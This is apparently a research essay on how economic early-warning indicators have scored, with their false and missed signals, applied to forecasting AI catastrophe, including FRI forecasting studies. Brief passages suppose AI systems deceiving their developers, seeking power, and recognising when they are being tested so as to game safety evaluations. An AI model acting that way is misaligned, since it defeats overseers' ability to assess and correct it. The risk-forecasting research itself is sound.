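This is a percentage change relative to the average of the two months, so a rise from 100 to 110 (+9.5%) and a fall back to 100 (-9.5%) cancel out exactly. A few components, such as the interest-rate gap, enter as levels instead, so a negative gap lowers the index every month, even if the gap stays the same.

Some components jump about far more than others, so the next step gives each a weight inversely proportional to its volatility. If $v_i$ is the standard deviation of component $i$'s monthly changes, its weight is

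$$r_i = \frac{1/v_i}{\sum_j 1/v_j}$$

An invented index has two components, building permits, with a standard deviation of 5%, and working hours, with a standard deviation of 0.5%. If permits have a weight of 0.09 and hours a weight of 0.91, a typical 5% move in permits shifts the index by about 0.45%, and so does a typical 0.5% move in hours. The Conference Board adds the weighted changes together, then adds a constant so that the index has the same long-run average growth rate as the Board's index of current conditions. Finally, it rescales the result so that the average for 2016 is 100.

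These weights do not reflect how well each component has predicted recessions. Fitting them to past recessions would be unreliable, because the index starts in 1959 and the United States had only nine recessions between then and 2020. Someone who fitted ten weights to nine recessions could match the past almost perfectly and still learn very little about the next one.

Movements in a composite index are hard to interpret. In September 2025 the index fell because consumers' expectations and new orders weakened, while stock prices and credit conditions pushed it up, according to The Conference Board's *Conference Board Leading Economic Index September 2025* (2025). The total doesn't show whether businesses were cutting back or investors had become nervous, and someone who distrusts stock prices as a guide to the economy has no reason to accept a number that includes them. People who already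 disagree about what matters can also disagree about which components to include and how to weight them.

The Conference Board treats the index as warning of a recession when two conditions hold in the same month. The index must have fallen at an annual rate of more than 4.3% over the previous six months. Its diffusion index, which runs from 0 to 100 and drops below 50 when most components are weakening, must also be at 50 or lower. The second condition prevents a collapse in one component from triggering a warning alone. The index was far from triggering a warning in the summer of 2026. It grew by 0.2% in the six months to July (Conference Board, 2026) and fell by 0.1% in August.

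Even this simple rule has changed. The Conference Board's *LEI for the U.S. Fell Again in August*, from September 2023, gives the threshold as −4.2%, and a year later the Conference Board (2024) gave it as −4.4%. Both releases required a diffusion index below 50, so exactly 50 was not enough. The 2023 release describes the threshold as a median, so it presumably moves when the yearly recalculation changes the index's history. The changes are small, but a 4.25% fall with most components weakening would have counted as a recession signal under the 2023 rule and would not under the 2026 rule.

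### Counting hits and false alarms

Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart built the standard method for scoring such warnings while studying currency crises, in which a country's currency plunges or its central bank burns through its reserves defending it. In Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart's *Leading indicators of currency crises* (1998), an indicator gives a signal whenever it crosses a set threshold, and the signal counts as correct if a crisis follows within 24 months. Every month in the data then falls into one of four boxes. With invented counts for 1,000 months:

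| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 80 (hits) | 120 (false alarms) |
| No signal | 120 (misses) | 680 (correctly quiet) |
| Total | 200 | 800 |

The hit rate is 80/200, or 40%, and the false-alarm rate is 120/800, or 15%. Dividing the second by the first gives the *noise-to-signal ratio*:

$$\frac{120/800}{80/200} = \frac{0.15}{0.40} = 0.375$$

A noise-to-signal ratio of 1 means that the indicator is useless, because it is as likely to signal in calm periods as before crises. The inverse of this ratio is the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, here about 2.7. The chance of a crisis within 24 months is 20% before any signal and 40% (80/200) after one, so 60% of the signals are false alarms.

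The unit in these counts is the month, not the crisis, so an indicator that signals in 10 of the 24 months before every crisis has a hit rate of 42%, even though it missed no crisis. The results also depend on the length of the window. A signal 30 months before a crisis counts as a false alarm if the window is 24 months, but as a hit if it is 36.

Kaminsky and her colleagues set each threshold at a percentile of the indicator's own history in each country, so exports must fall more steeply to trigger a warning in a country where they are volatile. The best performers in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* were exports, the deviation of the real exchange rate from its trend, the ratio of broad money to reserves, output, and share prices. In separate work, Kaminsky found that the best composite took account of each indicator's forecasting record, which is not a factor in the Conference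 Board's weights. She could use these records because the data pooled many crises from 20 countries.

### Choosing where to set the alarm

Any threshold trades misses against false alarms. Suppose the indicator in the table could also have a stricter threshold or a looser one:

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20% | 2% | 0.10 |
| Middle | 40% | 15% | 0.375 |
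| Loose | 80% | 45% | 0.56 |

The strict threshold has by far the best noise-to-signal ratio, but it gives no signal in four out of five months that precede a crisis. A central bank that worries more about missing a crisis than about raising a false alarm might well prefer the loose threshold, so choosing between them requires some judgment of how harmful each kind of error is, in addition to the ratio.

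Lucia Alessi and Carsten Detken, in *Quasi real time early warning indicators for costly asset price boom/bust cycles* (2011), put that view into a loss function:

$$L = \theta \times \text{miss rate} + (1-\theta) \times \text{false-alarm rate}$$

Here $\theta$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the policymaker minds missing a crisis. At $\theta = 0.3$ the strict threshold has the lowest loss, 0.254, and the loose one has the highest, 0.375. At $\theta = 0.7$ the order reverses, with 0.275 for the loose threshold and 0.566 for the strict one.

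Alessi and Detken then check whether using the indicator is better than having none. A policymaker who never sounds the alarm loses $\theta$, and one who always sounds it loses $1-\theta$. The *usefulness* of an indicator is the smaller of those two losses, minus $L$. At $\theta = 0.7$, the loose threshold has a usefulness of 0.025, barely better than always sounding the alarm, while the middle threshold has a usefulness of −0.165. A policymaker who cares enough about one kind of error can therefore do better by ignoring an indicator, even if it carries real information.

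The weight $\theta$ reflects both how bad each error is and how common crises are. In these data, where a fifth of months precede a crisis, $\theta = 0.7$ means treating a missed pre-crisis month as about nine times as bad as a false alarm. If only one month in a thousand preceded a crisis, the same $\theta$ would mean treating it as about 2,300 times as bad. Two people who agree on how bad each error is and on what the signal means can therefore want different alarm thresholds because one expects far fewer crises.

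A *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC, curve removes the need to choose $\theta$. It plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, from one that never triggers an alarm to one that always does. A useless indicator gives a diagonal line with an area of 0.5 beneath it, and a perfect one gives an area of 1. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen month before a crisis has a more alarming reading than a randomly chosen calm month. Joining the three points above to the bottom-left and top-right corners with straight lines gives an area of about 0.72.

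Mathias Drehmann and Mikael Juselius used this area to compare indicators in *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2014), because nobody knows policymakers' costs well enough to fix $\theta$. An indicator with a large area may still be useless if most of its hits come too late to act on, so they also required warnings to come at least a year and a half before a crisis, which gives policies time to work. They also wanted warnings to persist as the crisis approached. Of the indicators they tried, the gap between the credit-to-GDP ratio and its long-run trend did best well before a crisis, and the share of income going to debt payments did best closer to it.

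### Testing on what forecasters knew at the time

All these scores make an indicator look better than it is if the analyst chose its threshold using the same crises it is supposed to predict. The usual remedy is an out-of-sample test, in which the analyst fixes the method and then tries it on later events. Economists did this with the Asian currency crises of 1997 and reached different conclusions. Kaminsky found clear signs of distress as early as 18 months before the collapse, but it is easier to show that countries which later collapsed had looked unhealthy than to show that a model would have singled them out. Edison, in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, judged that a version of the signals approach did fairly well on some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 but had several weaknesses. Berg and Pattillo (1999) tested three models proposed before the crisis. They found two of them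 no help and the signals approach somewhat informative but unreliable.

An out-of-sample test can still make an indicator look too accurate if it uses figures that nobody had at the time. Statistical offices publish first estimates and revise them for years. In *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch (1991) tested the American index on real-time data, the figures available when a forecaster would have needed them. They also re-estimated their forecasting equations at each date using only the data then available. The index predicted output much less well than studies using the final, revised figures had suggested.

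Routine data revisions are only part of the explanation. The index's compilers also change its components, and they choose the new ones knowing which recessions the old ones missed. In 2012, for example, the Conference Board replaced three of the ten components, dropping the money supply from 1990 onwards. It expected better predictions partly because of how the new version performed "before and during the 2008-2009 recession". The change may have improved the index, but a good fit to a recession that was already over couldn't show that it had.

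The current index shows how past values can change. *Conference Board Leading Economic Index April 2026* (2026) put the April figure at 97.4. A month later, after the annual recalculation, the Conference Board (2026) reported a rise of 0.1% in May, to 99.3, which implies a revised April figure of about 99.2. Whether April met a rule that the index stay above 98 would therefore depend on which figure was used. Such revisions may not change the turning points, so a rule about growth is safer than one about levels, but it still needs to specify which edition of the data to use.

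Mitchell and Burns had proposed much the same test, done by hand, in 1938. They said an investigator should take the figures available six, four and two months before each past turning point, try to predict the turn, and count the recoveries predicted wrongly. They thought that keeping hindsight out of this was "a difficult feat in self-control", and that a very high score should make a careful person suspect that hindsight had influenced the predictions.

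### An outcome that everyone counts the same way

Each of these tests needs a list of past events that both the indicator's supporters and its critics accept. The NBER's dating committee provides this list for American recessions. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) plots the series the committee follows, including employment, industrial production, income excluding government transfers, sales and GDP. Those series can diverge. In November 2026, one revision lowered industrial growth since January 2025 by about 1.4 percentage points while another raised GDP growth. But economists who dispute the causes of a recession still use the same dates to score their forecasts of it.

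Economists also need enough events to test an indicator. Nine recessions are few, which is one reason to distrust a threshold set to a tenth of a percentage point. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart pooled data across countries to get a larger sample, 76 currency crises between 1970 and 1995.

No AI catastrophe has happened, so the left-hand column of the two-by-two table is empty. That makes the hit rate zero divided by zero, and the noise-to-signal ratio, the ROC curve and the loss function all depend on the hit rate. The right-hand column is almost as hard to fill. A currency signal counts as a false alarm if no crisis follows within 24 months, but if the warning window for AI is the rest of the century, nobody can call a signal false before 2100. Pooling data across countries doesn't help either, because an event that kills a tenth of humanity has no separate national histories to combine.

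## The record of false and missed signals in economics

Economists' indicators have missed some recessions and falsely signaled others. The people who built them have often explained in print what went wrong, and their explanations are useful to anyone designing a signal for an event that has never happened.

### The recession that an index missed in 1990

In the late 1980s the economists James Stock and Mark Watson tried to improve on the US government's index of leading indicators. In *New Indexes of Coincident and Leading Economic Indicators* (1989), they found two interest-rate measures particularly useful. One was how much more interest private borrowers pay than the government, and the other was the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, known as the slope of the yield curve. They picked seven series from a list of 55 and fitted a model to data from 1959 to September 1988.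 From May 1989 they published a monthly estimate of the chance that the economy would be in recession six months later.

The estimates looked very good on past data. The model gave a recession probability below 25% in 251 months, and the economy was in recession six months later in only four of them. The first live test also went well. The estimate rose to 32% in March 1989, then fell as interest rates eased, and no recession came that year. Until the spring of 1990, the model's errors in forecasting growth were about half as large as on past data.

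Stock and Watson's model missed the recession that began after July 1990 and lasted until March 1991. *A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators* (Stock and Watson, 1993) lists the model's monthly estimates of the probability of a recession six months ahead. For the eight months of that recession, the highest estimate was 7%. In August 1990, the model forecast that economic activity would grow at an annual rate of 3.6% over the next six months, but activity shrank at a rate of 7.3%.

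Stock and Watson then tested possible explanations for the failed forecast by changing the definition of a recession, substituting revised data, and trying simpler models with far fewer fitted parameters. None of these changes would have corrected the forecast. The problem was the choice of indicators. Just before the recessions that began in 1973, 1980 and 1981, the yield curve was inverted, with long-term interest rates below short-term ones. In July 1990 the ten-year rate was still 0.38 percentage points above the one-year rate. The earlier recessions had followed tight monetary policy, which shows up in interest rates. The 1990 recession came with a collapse in consumer and business confidence as war approached in the Persian Gulf.

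Only a few of the 45 other indicators that Stock and Watson examined gave a clear warning of the 1990 recession, among them building permits, consumer expectations and help-wanted advertising. They then drew up a new list of 15 series, leaving out interest rates and exchange rates and including some that had done well in 1990. They compared all 16,383 combinations of up to seven of these series. A model using the top-ranked combination would have given an 84% chance of recession in July 1990, and about 90% in each of the next three months. But the same model would have given little warning of the recessions that began in 1969 and 1973, and ambiguous signals before those of 1980 and 1981.

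Giving up on the yield curve after its poor performance in the 1990 recession would have been a mistake, because it gave some warning of the 2001 recession. Stock and Watson (2003), in *How Did Leading Indicator Forecasts Perform during the 2001 Recession?*, include it among the few indicators that did, while professional forecasters had trouble seeing the recession coming.

### Recession warnings from 2022 to 2025

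The Conference Board's Leading Economic Index peaked in February 2022 and then fell month after month. That December, *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession* (Ozyildirim, 2022) gave the Conference Board's forecast of a recession starting around the end of 2022 or early in 2023. The bond market also seemed to signal a recession, since by most measures the yield curve was inverted from the second half of 2022 until the second half of 2024.

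The predicted date of the recession kept getting later. In January 2024, The Conference Board's *LEI for the U.S. Inched Down in December* still predicted that output would shrink in the second and third quarters of that year. A month later, the Board's *About the Leading Economic Index and the Coincident Economic Index* (2024) withdrew the recession forecast and predicted near-zero growth for the same two quarters. The economy grew at an annual rate of 2.8% in the second quarter, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024).

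The Conference Board's forecast of a recession starting around the beginning of 2023 was a false alarm. Such a warning can't be called false right away, because the NBER dates recessions late, typically six to eighteen months after a turning point, as Stock and Watson estimate. But almost four years have now passed, and the latest peak in the NBER's chronology is still February 2020.

The yield curve's failure depends slightly on how one counts the time since it inverted. In 2018, Michael Bauer and Thomas Mertens of the San Francisco Fed found that recessions came between six months and two years after an inversion. Counted from the first inverted month, that period ended in the second half of 2024. If the count restarts each month that the curve stays inverted, the prediction remains open until late 2026. A question about such a signal therefore needs a stated starting point.

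The Conference Board's formal recession signal came on again in April 2025 and was still on in August. The Conference Board (2025) nevertheless said in July that it did not forecast a recession, and it was right not to. CME Group put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 4.4%, and Econbrowser gives 4.2% for the third quarter of 2026. The NBER could still find a short downturn between those quarters, but those figures make one unlikely. Consumer spending was flat in the latest two months of data, so a recession might conceivably be starting now. That would be too late to confirm a signal from the summer of 2025, since the signal usually comes about seven months before a recession.

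The Sahm rule is a simpler alarm, which the economist Claudia Sahm devised in 2019 to detect a recession soon after it starts. It takes the average unemployment rate over the latest three months and compares it with the lowest such average in the past year. A rise of half a percentage point or more triggers the rule. The jobs report of August 2, 2024 did so, with a reading of 0.53. (The margin was thin. Wikipedia's *Sahm rule* cites a blogger, Mike Shedlock, who rounded the unemployment rate less coarsely and got 0.49.)

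Sahm herself did not think a recession had begun, Daniel (2024) reported the same day in *This recession indicator is flashing red, but the 'Sahm Rule' creator says*. She explained that unemployment can rise because employers want fewer workers, as in a recession, or because more people start looking for work than employers can absorb at once. Her rule can't distinguish the two, and immigration had recently added many job seekers. The jobs data fit her explanation. The Economic Policy Institute's *Slowing job growth makes clear that the Fed has waited too long* (2024) attributed most of July's rise in unemployment to people joining the labour force, and employment among those aged 25 to 54 had risen. More than two years later, the NBER has dated no recession from that period.

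### Currency and banking crises

Models of financial crises have more past events to draw on, but their record is also mixed. Berg and Pattillo tested three models on the Asian crisis of 1997. All three had fitted earlier crises, but two were no help in predicting this one: the model by Jeffrey Frankel and Andrew Rose, and the model by Jeffrey Sachs, Aaron Tornell and Andrés Velasco.

The 2008 crisis allowed a different kind of test because it affected almost every country to some degree. In *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel measured how badly 107 countries suffered by combining changes in output, share prices, credit ratings and the exchange rate. Using data from 2006 and earlier, they could not link most of the commonly cited causes to the countries that suffered most. This was an easier task than a real forecast, because they already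 knew when the crisis had happened.

Frankel and George Saravelos later found, however, that countries with larger foreign reserves, and whose currencies had appreciated less beforehand, tended to fare better in 2008. Both measures had also performed well as indicators in studies of earlier crises. So they gave some advance indication of which countries were vulnerable, but little indication of when a crisis would start.

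### Why the signals failed

Overfitting is the most familiar cause of false and missed signals. A model chosen because it fits a few past events will also fit their accidental features. Stock and Watson chose seven series from 55 candidates, using data from 1959 to 1988 that contained five recessions. Their test of simpler models showed that they hadn't used too many fitted parameters, but it could not show that they had picked the right series, because five recessions with similar causes contain little information about a sixth with a different cause. An indicator can also appear to succeed by luck. The yield curve inverted in 2019 and a recession began after February 2020, which counts as a hit even though bond traders in 2019 were not forecasting a pandemic.

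In other cases the indicator had reflected a real relationship, but the economy changed. Four of the Leading Economic Index's ten components concern manufacturing. After the pandemic, consumers shifted their spending from goods back to services, so factories could struggle while the rest of the economy grew. The 2024 Sahm alarm has a similar explanation. The rule's record came mostly from decades in which a sharp rise in unemployment meant employers were cutting back. The Congressional Research Service points out that no theory explains why a rise of half a percentage point should mark a recession. The threshold comes from a pattern in a small sample, and without a theory it is hard to say in advance which changes would break that pattern.

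Data revisions can remove a signal after people have acted on it. In 2022 the first published figures showed US output falling for two quarters in a row, a popular rule of thumb for a recession. According to The Big Picture's *Thinking About the Sahm Rule…* (2024), this had not happened without an official recession since 1947. In September 2024 government statisticians revised the second quarter's small fall to a small rise, which removed the signal two years after the event. Revisions can also be wrongly blamed for a missed signal. The 1990 revisions were large, and changed October's fall in industrial production from almost 11% at an annual rate to 7.6%. But when Stock and Watson put the revised data into their model, its forecasts typically moved by less than 0.4 percentage points.

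A correct warning can also look false if someone acts on it and prevents the disaster. Suppose 100 warnings are all correct, and governments respond to every one and prevent 60 of the disasters. The record will show 40 hits and 60 false alarms, and the more disasters governments prevent, the worse it will look. The spring of 1989 may be an example, since interest rates eased soon after Stock and Watson's model gave a 32% chance of recession. Defenders of the Sahm rule can likewise point out that the Federal Reserve cut rates by half a percentage point in September 2024.

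The defence that a policy response prevented the recession is easy to abuse, but it can be checked. The response has to come before the expected recession, and early enough to work. The Fed's 2024 rate cut can't explain why no recession had started by August, when the Sahm rule indicated that one had, because the economy was already growing at 2.8% before the cut. The defence is weaker still for the Conference Board's forecast of December 2022, because the Fed kept raising rates until July 2023. The problem would be worse for AI, since the purpose of a warning is to make governments and companies act. If they halt a dangerous project and nothing happens, skeptics will call the warning a false alarm and worried experts will call it a success. The two camps would have to agree beforehand on which responses void the test.

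The remaining cause is Goodhart's law. Writing about the money supply in 1975, Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, argued that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. In the 1970s Britain penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too quickly, to hold down a measure of money that seemed to predict inflation. Banks moved lending into forms the measure didn't count. The official figure then understated how much credit there was, and jumped when the government lifted the restriction in 1980.

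None of the American recession alarms seems to have failed because of manipulation, perhaps because nobody had much to gain from it. AI safety tests are more vulnerable, because a company that must pass a test before releasing a product has a reason to train for the test, and some AI models can recognise when they are being tested.

### How little a clean record proves

Even an indicator that has never been wrong may have been lucky. Suppose one has stayed quiet through eight separate periods in which no recession followed. If its true false-alarm rate is $f$, the chance of eight clean periods in a row is $(1-f)^8$. The largest $f$ that still leaves a 5% chance of such a record is

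$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/8} \approx 0.31$$

At the usual 95% level of confidence, eight periods without a false alarm rule out only false-alarm rates above 31%, so the true rate could be 31% or 1%. If the hit rate is 80%, a false-alarm rate of 31% gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.6, while a rate of 1% gives a ratio of 80. By Bayes' rule, a skeptic who starts at 0.1% should go to 0.26% in the first case and to 7.4% in the second.

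Bringing the upper limit down to 5% would take 59 clean periods. Since 1945, American recessions have started about every 75 months on average, so 59 calm stretches between recessions would take roughly 370 years, and the economy would have to keep working the same way throughout.

The same formula applies to a run of correct alarms. If recessions followed all eight of an indicator's alarms, as many as 31% of its alarms could still be false in the long run. If the ninth is then false, that upper limit rises to 43%, and the simplest estimate is one in nine, or 11%. A single failure such as the Sahm rule's should therefore change opinions of an indicator only slightly, mainly by correcting the impression of reliability that a short record without errors had given.

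Kaminsky and her colleagues had data on 76 currency crises, but crises come in clusters, so pooling countries adds less evidence than that count suggests. When several Asian currencies fell within months of each other in 1997, researchers gained something closer to one new event than to several.

There have been no AI catastrophes, so the formula has 0 in place of 8, and the 95% range for an AI indicator's hit rate runs from 0% to 100%. More data from years without a catastrophe can't narrow that range. Smaller AI accidents could serve as cases, but only for people who already accept that they have the same causes as catastrophes.

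### What the indicators still do well

A fair test of an indicator compares it with a forecaster who knows only the long-run average. By the NBER's dates, the American economy has spent about 14% of the time since 1945 in recession, so a person who says "no recession" every month will be wrong about 14% of the time. In the 251 months when Stock and Watson's model gave a probability of recession below 25%, the same answer was wrong only 1.6% of the time. That is an improvement, though it comes from the data they used to build the model.

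The model's live forecasts were less impressive. From October 1988 to April 1990, while the economy was calm, its six-month growth forecasts had a typical error of 1.39 percentage points, a fifth less than the 1.75 for someone who always predicted average growth. For forecasts made from May to August 1990, when a recession was on the way, the model had no advantage. Its typical error was 7.62 points, against 7.61 for always predicting the average.

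The yield curve has a better record at longer horizons. Arturo Estrella and Frederic Mishkin found in 1998 that it was the best single predictor of American recessions more than one quarter ahead, and that adding other variables usually made its live forecasts worse. Glenn Rudebusch and John Williams found in 2009 that a simple yield-curve model had beaten professional forecasters at predicting recessions three and four quarters ahead. The yield curve gave a false alarm in 2022, after both studies were published, which weakens the evidence for it but doesn't refute it.

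Indicators are also good at the less ambitious task of recognising a recession that has already begun. In November 1990 Stock and Watson's model gave an 80% chance that the economy was in recession that month. The NBER announced the recession the following April, after it had ended. Stock and Watson called this a "modest success". Five months' notice can still help a government support people who are losing their jobs.

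Sahm proposed her rule as a trigger for automatic payments to households, which shows why an alarm can be useful even if it is often false. Suppose, for illustration, that the payments cost $100 billion and that paying promptly in a real recession prevents $300 billion of losses. The policy is then worthwhile as long as more than a third of the alarms are real. Even at the pessimistic limit of 43% false alarms, 57% would be real, well above that threshold.

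Skeptics and worried experts expect very different shares of alarms to be false, so the same alarm could justify an expensive response in one camp's view and only a cheap one in the other's.

### What people did after a false alarm

The Conference Board kept its index after withdrawing its recession forecast in February 2024. The index was still falling then, but six of its ten components had risen over the previous six months. Some market commentators accused the Conference Board of changing its rule to escape a bad forecast. This was mostly unfair, because the rule it had published by September 2023 already required widespread weakness among the components. In 2025, however, the rule signaled a recession, and the Conference Board's economists set it aside and used their own judgment to forecast slower growth. The Conference Board still describes the signal as meaning that a recession is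 "likely imminent or underway."

Their judgment in 2025 was better than the rule. But if a signal's owners can overrule it whenever they disagree with it, people who distrust each other can't use it to settle an argument. A skeptic watching in 2025 could reasonably have asked what reading would have made the owners forecast a recession.

After the Sahm alarm, Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez tried to improve the rule by adding job vacancies. Their version requires unemployment to rise and vacancies to fall, which should filter out cases where unemployment rises only because more people are looking for work. It fits American recessions back to 1930, while the original works only from the 1950s. Applied to July 2024, the new rule still gave a 40% chance that a recession had begun. That no recession followed doesn't refute a 40% forecast, but the change to the rule had not removed the false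 alarm.

Employ America, a group that campaigns for full employment, thought people were too concerned with whether the rule had been right. Its analysts noted that economists usually tune such rules to give no false alarms, so a recession is possible even when a rule has not been triggered. They thought rising unemployment was reason enough for the Fed to cut rates, whether or not a recession had started.

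Sahm's own response is the most useful precedent for the AI dispute, mainly because it was reported four days before the alarm. On July 29, 2024, when the rule's reading was 0.43, Fortune (2024) reported her view that the rule was probably overstating the weakness of the labour market because the pandemic and immigration had shifted the supply of workers. If she had first mentioned immigration after the alarm, nobody could have told whether it was an explanation or an excuse.

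## Studies that asked forecasters what would change their minds

Researchers can't test an AI indicator against past catastrophes, but they can ask people how they would respond to it. FRI has done this in two studies. For Conditional Trees, researchers interviewed experts about the warning signs they would look for, turned the answers into questions, and had superforecasters rate them. In the adversarial collaboration, skeptics and worried experts spent eight weeks looking for such questions together.

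Most of the forecasts in both studies date from 2023, so they are more than three years old. The studies also share participants. The eight superforecasters who rated the interview questions had just spent two months as skeptics in the collaboration, so a finding that appears in both studies has less independent support than it seems to have.

### From an interview to a question

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for their Conditional Trees project, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023. They wanted a mix of views, but 13 of the 21 experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%, and only one put it below 1%.

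An interview took about an hour. After a ten-minute explanation, the interviewee gave a probability for U, which in this study was AI-caused extinction by 2100. The interviewer then asked for events that might happen by a date such as 2030 and would make the interviewee noticeably more worried. The interviewee thought of several, chose one, described it in more detail, and gave a new forecast for U assuming it had happened. They usually repeated this for two later dates, such as 2050 and 2070, to produce a series of increasingly strong warnings.

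Suppose an interviewee initially puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 5%. If a leading company caught one of its AI systems deceiving its own staff by 2030, they would double their estimate to 10%. If AI systems then killed thousands of people by 2050, they would triple it to 30%. Adding branches for the events not happening turns this sequence into a tree.

Interviewees could apply the project's 10% minimum chance to each event by assuming that the earlier events had already happened, so the third event on a path could have an overall chance of only one in a thousand.

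FRI offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions. Its staff then turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions, although they left a few unfinished. They compared several wordings for each idea and looked for cases where a wording would give a misleading yes or no.

One interviewee imagined AI locking many people out of some important part of their lives, for instance by putting them on a blacklist, and the authorities responding badly. FRI called its version the "administrative disempowerment warning shot". It resolves yes if at least one of these things happens by 2030:

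- AI systems in some country cut off at least 1% of the population from a significant part of their money for a year or more, or block domestic access to assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP for that long.
- In a liberal democracy, AI systems keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, either by stopping them from voting or by throwing out their votes.
- AI systems restrict the movement of more than 3% of a country's residents for at least three months, for example through flight bans or cancelled passports.
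- AI systems restrict more than 10% of a population's access to the internet, or to legal parts of it, for at least three months.
- AI systems legally bar more than 5% of a country's citizens from certain housing or jobs for at least a year.

This question is precise, but it leaves out the authorities' bad response, an important part of the original idea. It may also count fairly ordinary events. FRI notes that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts over possible financial crime in 2019 and 2020. If each account belonged to a different person, that was more than 1% of the population. If AI software had made those decisions and the freezes had lasted a year, the question might have resolved yes without anyone thinking extinction had become more likely.

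### How the interview questions scored

The eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each question. FRI kept 11 questions, most of which had scored highly in this round or in a separate ranking by people standing in for the worried experts. It then added two popular questions from forecasting platforms. In July 2023, it asked the superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each of the 13 questions. A later survey added two more interview questions and eight more from the platforms.

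Eleven worried experts also took part, but each saw only a few questions, so four to six of them rated each question. The scores below are percentages of maximum VOI, averaged over the people who answered.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world responds ineffectively | 6.34% | not asked |
| By 2030, administrative disempowerment | 3.55% | 1.26% |
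| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years to 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| By 2050, developers shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2030, experts think extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and fairly cheap | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2070, investment in AI is high and safety indicators are poor | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| By 2070, no highly capable AI system is also aligned | 0.37% | 14.71% |
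| Highest-scoring platform question | 0.28% | not asked |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher with superforecasters than any of the ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). A difference this large would be unlikely if the two kinds were equally informative. Among questions with later deadlines, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but because so few people took part, that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = .10).

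The comparison favors the interview questions. FRI picked the platform questions for their popularity, and some cover topics like chess and robot football, which nobody proposed as warnings of extinction. The interview questions had also passed a filter that relied partly on the same eight people's opinions. To check that filter, FRI randomly kept two interview questions from the bottom half of the ranking. Superforecasters gave these two 0.02% and 0.26%, while the average for the platform questions was about 0.12%. This suggests that much of the interview questions' advantage probably comes from removing weak questions, which someone could also do with platform questions.

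A few people's answers also strongly affect the averages. One superforecaster gave administrative disempowerment only a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their forecast of AI catastrophe from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. For this person, the question scored 25% of the maximum. The other seven gave it an average chance of 18% and on average would not have changed their forecasts, perhaps because they were imagining something like the bank freezes. Without that one answer, the question's average score falls from 3.55% to about 0.5%. The top question, about a million deaths, also ranks first because of one person's strong opinion. The superforecasters agreed most about the value of the pathogen question.

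For the worried experts, the later questions were much more informative than those resolving by 2030, with average scores of 5.9% versus 0.63% (p = .043). This limits their use as early warnings. The most informative question for these experts, whether a capable and aligned AI system exists, doesn't resolve until 2070 ("aligned" means that the system reliably does what people want). If no such system existed by then, superforecasters would become slightly less worried, presumably because they would suspect that nobody had built an AI system that capable.

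FRI staff and collaborators stood in for the experts and predicted their preferences badly. Among the 2030 questions, the experts' second favourite was one of the two that FRI had picked at random from the bottom half. FRI may therefore have discarded questions that would have suited the experts better.

Seven of the superforecasters also made forecasts for all sixteen combinations of outcomes on four high-scoring questions, about disempowerment, pathogens, a million deaths and power-seeking. Their average forecast of extinction was 0.94%. It would rise by a factor of 10.7 if all four events happened, to about 10%, the low end of the concerned camp's forecasts, and fall to about 0.3% if none did.

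That starting average was 0.25% in July 2023. By the time of the combinations survey, in early 2024, two of the seven had roughly quadrupled their forecasts, one of them from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues don't know whether recent events or the exercise itself changed these people's minds.

### Eight weeks of discussion in 2023

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, and published it in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). An adversarial collaboration asks people who disagree to describe each other's views fairly and to agree beforehand on what evidence should move each side.

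FRI recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the probability of human extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. FRI found them partly through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. In this study, U was an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years.

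The skeptics read essays and other material arguing that AI is dangerous, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists. The two groups debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

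The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to governments and the public starting to take AI risk more seriously. Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

In a survey at the end, FRI asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, and the answers support Karger's view that the two groups largely understood each other. The concerned participants correctly reported that skeptics thought extinction would take many separate failures, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger was mostly theoretical. The skeptics described the concerned group's arguments about as well. This makes simple ignorance of the other side's arguments an unlikely explanation for a gap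 this large, although being able to summarise an argument doesn't prove deep understanding, and some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

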